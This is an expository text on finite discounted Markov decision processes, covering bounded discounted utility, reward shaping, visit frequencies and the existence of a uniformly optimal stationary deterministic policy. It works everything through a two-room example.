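# Expected discounted utility as the objective of a formal agent, and why the best policy does not depend on the start state

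## The agent, its environment and its start state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in a world that responds partly at random. It grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and computer scientists now use it too. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. In the most common version of the theory, the agent's objective is expected discounted utility, which is the sum of all its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

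Such an agent may begin in any of several states. A robot may switch on with a full battery or an almost empty one, and a patient may first see a doctor early or late in an illness. With finitely many states and actions, and with discounting, a single rule of action is best from every start. *The Fundamental Theorem*, in RL Theory's lecture notes, describes this result as "somewhat surprising". A rule can hold separate instructions for separate states, but that only partly explains the result. The agent moves between states, so the instruction for one state affects how well the agent does from another. It is therefore not obvious that a rule can be ideal from one start without giving poorer results from a different one.

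### The parts of a Markov decision process

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. Each step also has a numerical reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state, while RL Theory uses only the state and the action. The difference is slight, because an agent that maximises an expected sum can first average the reward over the possible next states.

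The discount factor γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 the next step's reward has weight 0.9 and the one after that has weight 0.81. The discounted utility of a sequence of rewards is their weighted sum. The value V(s) of a rule for choosing actions is the discounted utility it yields on average when the agent starts in state s.

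The start distribution gives the probability that the agent begins in each state. Textbooks differ on whether it is part of the definition of an MDP. Grand-Clément lists it among the components, while RL Theory leaves it out of the definition and introduces it only when a policy is run in the MDP and needs a start state. If one policy is best from every start state, it is best under both definitions.

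A fixed start is the special case in which one state has probability 1. For any start distribution, the expected discounted utility is the average of V(s) over the states, weighted by their starting probabilities. A rule that is best from every state is therefore best for every start distribution, so it is enough to compare rules state by state.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything that the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the calculation of its reward, even when that calculation runs on a chip inside the robot. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know every transition probability and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

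An MDP has the Markov property when the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's risk of running flat depends on the age of its battery as well as its current charge, then "low charge" is too coarse a state, and the modeller has to add the battery's age. If no smaller state is enough, the whole past can serve as the state, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, though an agent described that way never returns to a state it has left.

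Rawat also clarifies terms that confuse readers from economics. In economics, utility is part of a person's preferences and the analyst has to infer it from the person's choices, whereas in an MDP somebody writes the reward down in advance. A "policy" in economics is usually a government's rule, such as a tax schedule, but in an MDP it is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

### Two rooms

The two-room example is small enough to solve by hand. The agent is in room A or room B, has two actions in each, and discounts with γ = 0.9.

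| Current room | Action | Reward | Next room | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 1 |
| A | go | 0 | B | 1 |
| B | stay | 2 | B | 1 |
| B | return | 3 | A | 1 |

Each action has only one possible outcome, so chance can enter only through the start state or through an agent that randomises. Return gives a larger reward than any other action but leads to the room where staying is rewarded less, while Go gives no reward but leads to the room where staying is rewarded more. In the best-known example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a can-collecting robot with two battery levels faces the same trade-off between immediate and later reward. It receives no reward while it recharges, but can then search for cans without the risk of running flat.

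### Policies, from the most general to the simplest

A history is the alternating sequence of states and actions from the first state to the current one. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. This definition is deliberately broad, and includes even rules that nobody could write down, because a claim about the best policy should compare it with all possible policies.

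The class of history-dependent policies contains three smaller classes, each inside the one before. Consider a commuter who sees each morning whether it is wet or dry and then takes the bus or her bicycle. If she takes the bus today because she cycled through rain yesterday, her policy is history-dependent. If she cycles in the rain for her first month in the job and takes the bus in the rain from then on, her policy is time-dependent, because her choice depends only on the weather and the date. If she tosses a coin on every wet morning and cycles on every dry one, her policy is stationary, because only the current state affects the odds. If she always takes the bus when it is wet and cycles when it is dry, her policy is stationary and deterministic.

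Some of these names vary. Grand-Clément calls the time-dependent class Markovian, and RL Theory calls stationary policies memoryless. The statistician David Blackwell used "stationary" in the present sense in his 1970 paper *On stationary policies*, whose abstract is in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica.

The classes differ enormously in size, even with two rooms. Over the first ten steps, a deterministic time-dependent policy requires 20 choices, one for each room at each step, so there are 1,048,576 such policies. A deterministic history-dependent policy requires a choice for each of 2,046 possible histories, which gives 2 to the power 2,046 policies. A stationary deterministic policy requires only two choices, one for each room, however long the agent runs.

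The size of a policy also matters in practice. According to RL Theory, if the best policies needed an ever longer memory, just describing one could take infinite time. Randomised policies are easier to store but awkward to justify. In medicine, for example, Grand-Clément points out that a doctor would have to explain to colleagues why a random number generator had picked the therapy.

The two-room example has four stationary deterministic policies. Each takes its name from its action in A followed by its action in B.

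| Policy | Rewards from a start in A | Rewards from a start in B |
|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| go-stay | 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| stay-return | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 1, 1, 1, … |
| go-return | 0, 3, 0, 3, … | 3, 0, 3, 0, … |

With γ = 0.9, go-return has a higher discounted sum than stay-stay from A, where it collects 3 every other step and stay-stay collects 1 every step. From B, go-return has the lower sum, because stay-stay collects 2 every step there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines one policy as at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state, so these two policies can't be ranked, and neither can many other pairs. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked need not have a best member, since each policy in a set could easily be best from a different start state.

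If the agent starts in B, stay-stay and go-stay produce the same rewards, because the agent never enters A and so never uses its instruction for A. Neither policy is better for that start. The theory therefore distinguishes between two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is optimal for a start if it has the highest expected discounted utility from that start state or start distribution, and uniformly optimal if it is optimal from every start state. A policy of the first kind may choose a bad action in a state that it never reaches. Grand-Clément compares this distinction to one in game theory, where a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires sensible play even in branches that the players never visit.

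### Why models of agency use this framing

An MDP separates three things that people tend to mix up when they talk about agents. The rewards and γ describe the agent's goal, the state describes its situation, and the transition probabilities describe how the world works. In the two-room example, doubling the reward for staying in A would change only the goal, locking the door would change only how the world works, and moving the agent from A to B before the first step would change only its situation. Without this separation, it would be hard to ask whether the best policy depends on the start state, because changing the start state might also change the goal.

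Research on agency uses the same separation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes the rewards and the discount factor from an MDP, calls what remains a controlled Markov process, and specifies goals independently of it. This makes it easy to relate three problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the world. The paper's theorem addresses the third problem, showing how to recover an approximate model of the world from a policy that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The paper also defines an optimal agent as one that does as well as possible from every initial state that has positive probability. However, its goals are conditions such as "reach this state eventually", not discounted sums, so the result about discounted utility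 does not automatically apply to its agents.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of how far a decision is directed at a given utility function, in MDPs and in causal models more broadly. The score is high when the hypothesis that the decision optimises that function predicts the behaviour well. The goal has to be specified separately so that one can test different goals against the same behaviour in the same environment.

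This convenient framing may not fit every agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces goal-directed learning to three signals that pass between agent and environment (actions, states and rewards), but says that these may not be enough for every problem of learning to make decisions.

### The claim

With these definitions the claim fits into one sentence:

**In a finite MDP with γ below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is uniformly optimal.**

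There is a policy that assigns one action to each state and whose value V(s), in every state s, is at least as high as that of any other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. An agent that follows this policy therefore cannot do better, from any start state, by remembering its history or randomising its actions.

The sentence above means that a single policy is best from every start state. This is stronger than the claim that every start state has a best policy, which would allow one policy to be best from A and another from B. The word "some" allows for ties. If a modeller adds a second action to room A with the same reward and next room as "stay", any policy that stays in A has the same value as one that takes the new action there instead.

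The claim is standard. Grand-Clément includes it in what he calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs" and proves it by comparing actions one step ahead. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a theorem in Puterman's textbook on MDPs for the existence of an optimal stationary deterministic policy in the finite discounted case.

The condition that the MDP be finite matters because an infinite MDP may have no best policy. RL Theory gives the example of an agent that may choose any positive number a and receives a reward of 1 − 1/a. A larger a always gives a larger reward, so the agent has no best action and therefore no best policy from any start state.

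## Why bounded, discounted rewards have a finite utility

An agent that runs forever collects infinitely many rewards, so its discounted utility is an infinite sum. Such a sum may grow without limit or never settle on a value. Showing that one policy is best from every start state requires comparing these sums, which only makes sense if each is a finite number. Each sum is guaranteed to be finite if γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds some fixed number M in size.

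### The bound and the tail

The first reward adds at most M to the discounted utility, the second at most γM and the third at most γ²M. Let S be the most that the first n rewards can add:

S = M + γM + γ²M + … + γⁿ⁻¹M

Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first term of one sum and the last term of the other, which leaves S − γS = M − γⁿM. Therefore:

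S = M(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and S rises towards M/(1 − γ) without passing it. The absolute value of discounted utility is therefore at most M/(1 − γ). In the two-room example, M is 3 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 3/0.1 = 30. No policy reaches 30, because none can earn 3 twice in a row. Staying in B for ever gives 2/0.1 = 20.

The same bound applies when the rewards are random. If every possible sequence of rewards has a discounted utility between −30 and 30, so does their average. For rewards between −1 and 1, *Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) derives a bound of 1/(1 − γ), which holds for any policy and any start state. A finite MDP always has a suitable M, because it has finitely many possible rewards and one of them must be the largest in absolute value. *Infinite Horizon Discounted Cost Problems* (2009), a chapter of course notes on control theory, adds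 that the bound allows the average to be taken at each step before summing, so the expected discounted utility equals the sum of the expected rewards, each weighted by its power of γ.

A similar argument limits how much later rewards can add to the utility. After n steps the next reward has weight γⁿ, so all the remaining rewards together add at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, γⁿ first falls below 1% at n = 44, where it is about 0.0097. In the two-room example, rewards lie between 0 and 3, so the utility is at most 30 and the rewards after the first 44 steps add at most about 0.29. Two policies that make the same choices for those 44 steps can therefore differ in value by at most about 0.29.

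*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an "effective horizon" as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. For a fraction of 1%, it is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a fraction of one half, which gives about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9. When the weights are powers of γ, the horizon is equally long at every point in the run. With other weights its length changes. For example, it grows as the run goes on if the weights fall as a power of elapsed time.

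### What goes wrong without discounting

Suppose the agent in the two-room example doesn't discount, so γ = 1. From A, stay-stay earns 1 at every step, and go-stay earns 0 once and then 2 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 100 and 198. Over an endless run both totals are infinite, so neither is larger, even though go-stay has the larger total from the third step onwards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, therefore do not allow two infinite values to be compared.

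An undiscounted total may also fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so it never converges. With γ = 0.9, the same rewards have a discounted utility of 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

Powers of γ shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite because each is the same fraction of the one before. Some weights fall towards 0 too slowly. For example, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity.

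Some problems need no discounting because the rewards are sure to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal with certainty, so its total reward is finite under any sensible policy. For runs that never end, another option is to maximise average reward, the long-run mean reward per step.

### Rewards that grow

Discounting can't produce a finite sum if the rewards grow too fast. Suppose the reward at step t is 2^t. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.9^t × 2^t = 1.8^t, so the terms keep growing and the sum is infinite. No finite MDP can generate these rewards, because they are all different and a finite MDP has only finitely many reward values. The model would need infinitely many states, for example by including the number of elapsed steps in the state.

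Bounded rewards are sufficient for a finite discounted sum, but not necessary. For example, rewards of 1.05^t eventually exceed any bound, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted rewards are 0.945^t, which sum to 1/0.055, or about 18.2. In general, if rewards grow by a factor g at each step, their discounted sum is finite whenever gγ < 1. For γ = 0.9, this means the sum is finite if rewards grow by less than about 11.1% per step.

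Some standard engineering problems put no limit on the size of rewards or costs. In linear-quadratic control, the cost at each step rises with the square of the system's distance from its target, and that distance may be arbitrarily large. *Infinite Horizon Discounted Cost Problems* calls the assumption of bounded costs "quite problematic" for this reason. One alternative is to assume that all costs have the same sign. The running total then moves in only one direction, so it has a limit, although that limit may be infinite.

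In *Discounted Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rates*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2011) let costs depend on a quantity that may grow without limit, but require the discount rate to exceed the fastest rate at which the expected value of that quantity can grow. Under some further conditions, they prove that a stationary deterministic policy is still optimal among all randomised and history-dependent policies.

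### Finite outcomes with an infinite average

Whether each reward is bounded does not determine whether the total is finite. A reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total without discounting. Rewards of 1.05 to the power t grow without limit, but their discounted total is only 18.2 if the discount factor is 0.9. When rewards depend on chance, the agent must also average over all possible totals, and this average can be infinite even if every total is finite.

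The classic example of an infinite expectation is the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle in probability theory. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds 1 to the expected prize. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected prize is infinite, although the player is certain to receive a finite one.

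Suppose an agent receives this prize as its first reward and nothing afterwards. Discounting makes no difference, because the first reward has weight 1. Every sequence of rewards has a finite discounted utility, but the expected discounted utility is infinite. It would also be infinite if all the prizes were doubled, so the agent could not use it to choose between the two gambles. The same problem arises without discounting when an agent compares endless rewards of 1 with endless rewards of 2.

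The result changes if each toss takes a whole step. The prize for heads on toss n then has weight 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so that ending adds 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ to the expectation instead of 1, and the sum over all endings is 10. The expectation is finite here because the doubling of the prizes cancels the halving of their probabilities, so the discounting makes the terms shrink. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, such calculations are unnecessary because every possible total lies within a fixed bound.

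### Discounting as a chance of survival

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the agent continues after each step. Suppose the agent adds up its rewards without discounting and is certain to receive the first one. After each step, it stops for good with probability 1 − γ, whatever it has done so far. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* gives the example of a robot that can break down, and Dewanto and Gallagher mention someone shutting a robot down and the death of a living organism.

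This agent's expected total reward equals the expected discounted utility of an agent that never stops. To receive the reward at step t, counting the first step as step 0, it has to survive t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. Survival doesn't depend on the states or the actions, so its expected reward at step t is γ^t times an unbreakable agent's expected reward at that step. Adding these amounts over all steps gives the expected discounted utility. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Puterman's textbook on MDPs for this identity.

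The same sum gives the mean lifetime. An agent that earns 1 per step has a total equal to the number of steps it lives, so it lives 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the number of the last step, which averages 9 because the count begins at 0. Lifetimes vary widely. More than half of these agents stop within 7 steps, and fewer than 1 in 100 live longer than 44, which is the tail bound expressed as a probability.

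The two agents have the same expected total but different spreads. An unbreakable agent that stays in B has a discounted utility of exactly 20. A breakable one earns 2 per step for a random number of steps, so its total averages 20 but exceeds 30 about one time in five. Anyone who cared about risk as well as the average would have to treat the two agents differently.

This reading also requires the chance of survival to be constant. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. In the original two-room example, the values from A are 10 for stay-stay and 18 for go-stay. If a breakable agent survived each step with probability 0.95 in A but only 0.8 in B, it would earn 20 on average with stay-stay and only 9.5 with go-stay. To represent this, a modeller can add a final state with no further rewards and give each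 action its own probability of leading there.

The expected total may be finite even then. In Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), the chance that play stops depends on the current state and the players' choices. *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on that paper, shows that if the chance of stopping is always at least s, the expected total is at most M/s in size. With M = 3 and s = 0.1, this bound is again 30.

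### Changing the scale and the zero point

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking unchanged if the process never ends, because it adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value. With γ = 0.9, an extra 5 per step adds 50 to the value of every policy from every state. Grand-Clément points out that neither change affects which policies are optimal.

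A negative reward is therefore not bad in any absolute sense. The bound M/(1 − γ) also depends partly on where the modeller puts zero. If every reward in the two-room example falls by 1.5, no reward is larger than 1.5 in size, and the bound falls from 30 to 15. But values may now lie anywhere from −15 to 15, which is as wide a range as the original 0 to 30.

Other changes can alter the ranking even if they keep the rewards in the same order, because the ranking also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. For example, squaring the rewards in the two-room example turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9. Starting from B, this raises the value of go-stay from 20 to 40 and the value of go-return from about 15.8 to about 47.4, so go-return now ranks higher.

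Another, more flexible change is always safe in an endless process. The modeller assigns any number Φ to each state, then adds γ times the next state's Φ to each reward and subtracts the current state's Φ. The table shows the result in the two-room example when Φ is 0 in A and 10 in B.

| Action | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
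| Stay in B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Return from B to A | 3 | −10 | −7 |

In the discounted sum, the amounts added to the rewards cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the number for the start state, with a minus sign. Every policy therefore keeps its old value from A and loses exactly 10 from B. The change depends on the start state but not on the policy, so the ranking of policies from each start is the same as before.

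This result comes from a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the theorem also has a converse: apart from changes of scale and zero point, no other added reward of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies for all transitions and original rewards.

### Episodes that end at different times

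Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if the agent's choices affect when the process ends. Suppose that room A also has an exit that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Staying in A forever has a value of 10 and leaving at once has a value of 5, so staying is better. Subtracting 1 from every reward reduces the value of staying to 0 and the value of leaving to 4, so leaving becomes better. The agent that stays loses 1 at every step, a total of 10 after discounting, while the agent that leaves loses 1 only once.

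Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of an n-step episode by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. According to *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026), subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to finish as soon as possible, and adding a large enough one encourages the agent to delay the end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the constant is harmless if all possible runs from any given state have the same length.

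That paper is about learning rewards from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. If the learning method assumes people prefer the piece with the larger sum of rewards, and both pieces are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums by the same amount, so the constant cannot be determined from the preferences. The learned rewards may be off by a constant that changes the best behaviour in a task of variable length. The paper suggests this may partly explain why researchers often give all their tasks a fixed length.

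De Asis and colleagues fix the problem by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever with no reward, so the constant must be subtracted there too. In the example with the exit, the subtraction of 1 continues after the agent has left, so leaving loses 10 in total, just as staying does. Their method subtracts the whole 10 at the final step, which gives leaving a value of −5 and staying a value of 0, restoring the original gap of 5. Shifting rewards is useful in practice because subtracting an estimate of the average reward removes a large offset that all the values share. In their experiments, this often allowed agents to learn from less experience.

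## Ranking policies by the states they lead to

The value of a policy is an average over all the runs it could produce, and there can be infinitely many if chance plays a part. Calculating the average doesn't require listing them, because it depends only on how likely the agent is, at each step, to be in each state and take each action there.

### From a policy to a distribution over histories

Suppose an agent in the two-room example starts in A, tosses a fair coin at every step and changes rooms on heads. The probability that it goes to B, stays there for one step and then returns to A is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. In general, the probability of a finite history is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability for the action and the transition probability for the next state, so it doesn't depend on the rewards.

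Multiplying probabilities doesn't work for infinite histories. Each toss halves the probability, so every infinite history of the coin-tossing agent has probability 0, even though one of them is bound to happen. We therefore assign probabilities to sets of infinite histories. For example, the set of all histories from A that begin with go, stay and return has probability 1/8.

By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, exactly one distribution over infinite histories meets three requirements: the first state follows the start distribution, the action after each history follows the policy, and the next state after each action follows the transition probabilities. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (Adelman and Olivares-Nadal, 2024) uses this result to define the process.

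This distribution over histories determines a distribution over states at each step. For example, the probability of being in B at step 3 is the total probability of all histories that are in B at step 3. If the policy is stationary or time-dependent, the distribution over states at one step is enough to calculate the next. The coin-tossing agent is certain to be in A at step 0, and from step 1 onwards it is in each room with probability 1/2. An agent that follows go-return from A is certain to be in A at even steps and in B at odd steps, so its distribution never converges.

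The shortcut seems to fail for a history-dependent policy, whose choice in A may depend on how the agent got there. *Markovian Policy* (Mansour, 1999) gives a way round this for any fixed start state. It constructs a new policy that depends only on the current state and time. In each state at each step, the new policy chooses each action with the original policy's average probability of choosing it, taken over all the histories that lead there. Both policies begin in the same state. If they have the same distribution over states at one step, they also choose actions with the same average probabilities in each state, so they have the same distribution over states at the next step. The two policies therefore have the same distribution over states and actions at every step, although their complete histories may be quite different.

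### Value as a sum over time

Let E[Rₜ] be the average reward at step t, taken over all histories. The value of a policy from state s is then

V(s) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

Each E[Rₜ] depends only on the distribution of states and actions at step t. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's probability at that step times its reward.

The formula averages the reward at each step and then sums over time, whereas the definition of value sums first and then averages. For the first n steps the order makes no difference, because the average of a finite sum is the sum of the averages. The later rewards change the average by at most the tail bound γⁿM/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the two calculations give the same answer.

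Without bounded rewards and discounting, the order of adding and averaging can matter. For example, a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss and stops at the first win. If she first wins on the third toss, she has lost 1 and 2 and won 4, which leaves her 1 ahead. She ends up 1 ahead no matter when she first wins, and she eventually wins with probability 1, so her average total is 1. But each bet has an average gain of 0, so the averages add up to 0.

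In the two-room example the formula takes two lines. In A, the coin-tossing agent earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. In B it earns 2 or 3, an average of 2.5. From step 1 onwards it is equally likely to be in either room, so its average reward is 1.5. The weights from step 1 onwards are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9. Therefore:

V(A) = 0.5 + 1.5 × 9 = 14

V(B) = 2.5 + 1.5 × 9 = 16

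The two values differ by 2, the difference in the first reward, because after one toss this agent's expected future rewards no longer depend on where it started.

### Discounted visit frequencies

We can group the same sum by state instead of by time. The discounted visit frequency of a state is the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step, weighted by powers of γ. When the coin-tossing agent starts in A, the frequency of A is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 and that of B is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Multiplying each frequency by the average reward in that room and adding the results gives 5.5 × 0.5 + 4.5 × 2.5 = 14, as before.

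The frequencies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, because the agent is always in some state. For a breakable agent, which survives each step with probability γ, each frequency is the average number of steps it spends in that state. If it starts in A and tosses coins, it spends an average of 5.5 steps in A and 4.5 in B. Some courses, including the University of Washington course that set *Homework 3*, multiply the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.55 and 0.45, the probabilities that the breakable agent makes its last step in A and in B, respectively.

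Frequencies can also count each action separately. Since the agent tosses a fair coin, its 5.5 for A splits into 2.75 for stay and 2.75 for go, and its 4.5 for B splits into 2.25 for stay and 2.25 for return. The value is then each frequency times the reward for that action:

2.75 × 1 + 2.75 × 0 + 2.25 × 2 + 2.25 × 3 = 14

This separates the agent's behaviour from its rewards. If a modeller squares all the rewards, the frequencies stay the same and only the multiplication has to be redone, which gives a value of 32. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that two policies with the same state-action frequencies have the same value for every possible reward function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use visit frequencies to study which actions are optimal under most reward functions.

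### The matrix form

A stationary policy uses the same odds at every step, so a single matrix describes how the agent moves. Let L be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The matrix Lᵗ then gives the probabilities of moving from s to s′ in t steps. If r is the list of average rewards in each state under the policy, the formula for value becomes

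V = r + γLr + γ²L²r + … = (I − γL)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second equality is the matrix version of the geometric series. Multiplying I + γL + γ²L² + … by I − γL cancels every term except I, so the infinite sum is the inverse of I − γL.

For the coin-tossing agent, every entry of L is 0.5. The matrix I − γL has 0.55 on the diagonal and −0.45 elsewhere, and its inverse contains the visit frequencies:

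| Start | Frequency of A | Frequency of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Multiplying each row by the average rewards, 0.5 and 2.5, gives the values 14 and 16. One matrix inversion evaluates a stationary policy from every start state at once, though Grand-Clément warns that this takes a lot of computation when there are many states. A time-dependent policy has a different matrix at each step, so this formula doesn't apply to it.

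### Flow equations

Visit frequencies can't be just any numbers, because an agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. It can begin in the state or move there from somewhere else, and a move brings it there one step later, which costs a factor of γ. Hence, for every state:

frequency of the state = probability of starting there + γ × total frequency of moves into it

These are called flow equations, by analogy with water in a network of pipes. In the two-room example, let w and x be the frequencies of stay and go in A, and let y and z be the frequencies of stay and return in B. For a start in A, the equations are:

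w + x = 1 + 0.9(w + z)

y + z = 0.9(x + y)

The coin-tossing agent satisfies both equations, since 5.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5 and 4.5 = 0.9 × 5. If the agent starts in B, the 1 moves from the first equation to the second.

Conversely, any four non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations are the frequencies of some policy. So finding the best policy for a start in A means choosing non-negative w, x, y and z to maximise w + 2y + 3z, subject to the two equations. This is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. Optimising the policy's probabilities directly is harder. Grand-Clément shows with a small example that value can depend on products of the probabilities chosen in different states, so it need not have the simple shape that standard optimisation methods rely on.

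### A stationary match for every policy

A stationary policy that produces a given set of frequencies is easy to construct. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of the state's total frequency. If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state and any action will do.

Suppose an agent starts in A, stays there once, then goes to B and stays there for good. No stationary deterministic policy does this, because the agent chooses stay at step 0 and go at step 1 in the same room. This behavior has frequencies of 1 for stay in A, 0.9 for go and 8.1 for stay in B, so its value is 1 + 0 + 16.2 = 17.2. The stationary policy with the same frequencies stays in A with probability 1/1.9, about 0.53, and always stays in B, so its value is also 17.2.

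The two agents have the same discounted totals but behave differently. The first always leaves A at step 1, while the second leaves immediately in about 47% of its runs and stays five times or more in about 4% of them. The totals match only if the probability of staying is 1/(1 + γ), which would be 2/3 at γ = 0.5.

Every policy has such a match, including every history-dependent one. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies* credits Borkar with discovering this for discounted problems, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites his 1988 paper for the proof. The result covers many policies that learning systems use in practice, such as ensembles of policies and policies that are updated while the agent runs (*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, 2022). *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and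 Tachet Des Combes, 2023) says that textbooks had reported the result for decades for countable states and actions. The paper extends it to continuous spaces and shows that it can fail when frequencies are infinite. With discounting, the frequencies are finite because they add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Denardo and colleagues show that the frequencies of any policy are a weighted average of those of stationary deterministic policies, and that the policies in the average can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. For example, the frequencies of the agent that stays once and then goes are one tenth of those of stay-stay plus nine tenths of those of go-stay. Its value is the same weighted average of their values, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. For the coin-tossing agent starting in A, the weights are 27.5% on stay-stay, 25% on go-stay and 47.5% on go-return.

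A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so for any given start state, no policy has a higher value than the best stationary deterministic policy. In the two-room example, this reduces the search from infinitely many policies to four.

### Treating the distribution as the state

Since the distribution over states at one step determines the next, it can serve as the state of a new decision process. Let p be the probability that the agent is in A. At each step, a planner chooses the probability a of staying if the agent is in A and the probability b of returning to A if it is in B. The next value of p is pa + (1 − p)b, and the expected reward is pa + (1 − p)(2 + b). If the agent starts in A and a and b are always 1/2, p goes from 1 to 0.5 and stays there, and the expected reward is again 0.5 at the first step and 1.5 at every later step.

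Nothing in the new process is random, because all the uncertainty is inside p. But instead of two states, it has a continuum of them, one for every number from 0 to 1. Shreve and Bertsekas studied processes of this kind in 1979, mainly to prove theorems about the original MDP. Adelman and Olivares-Nadal are more interested in the constraints that the new process can express. For example, a planner can require that the probability of being in A never exceeds 0.3 after the first few steps, or limit the risk of high costs at each step. Neither requirement fits easily into a standard MDP, where constraints usually apply either to the actions available in a state or to an average over the whole run.

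### Four policies and two starts

The table gives the frequencies and values of the four stationary deterministic policies. In each pair of frequencies, the first is for A and the second for B.

| Policy | Frequencies from A | Value from A | Frequencies from B | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 10, 0 | 10 | 0, 10 | 20 |
| go-stay | 1, 9 | 18 | 0, 10 | 20 |
| stay-return | 10, 0 | 10 | 9, 1 | 12 |
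| go-return | 5.26, 4.74 | 14.21 | 4.74, 5.26 | 15.79 |

Go-return is better than stay-stay by 4.21 when the agent starts in A, and worse by the same amount when it starts in B. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, both policies have a value of 15. Go-return is better if the agent is more likely to start in A, and stay-stay is better if it is more likely to start in B.

The state-by-state comparison therefore does not rank these two policies. DTU Compute's *Lecture 9* (2024) calls it a partial ordering. The comparison ranks the other five pairs in the table, but randomised policies add more unranked pairs. For example, the coin-tossing agent, with values of 14 and 16, is unranked against both stay-stay and go-return.

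Even so, go-stay has the highest value in both columns, though it ties with stay-stay from B. Visit frequencies don't explain why one policy is best from both states. They show that one of the four policies must be best from A and one from B, but the flow equations differ for each start, so these are two separate problems that could have different solutions. Grand-Clément gives this dependence as the reason uniform optimality is harder to prove from frequencies than from values.

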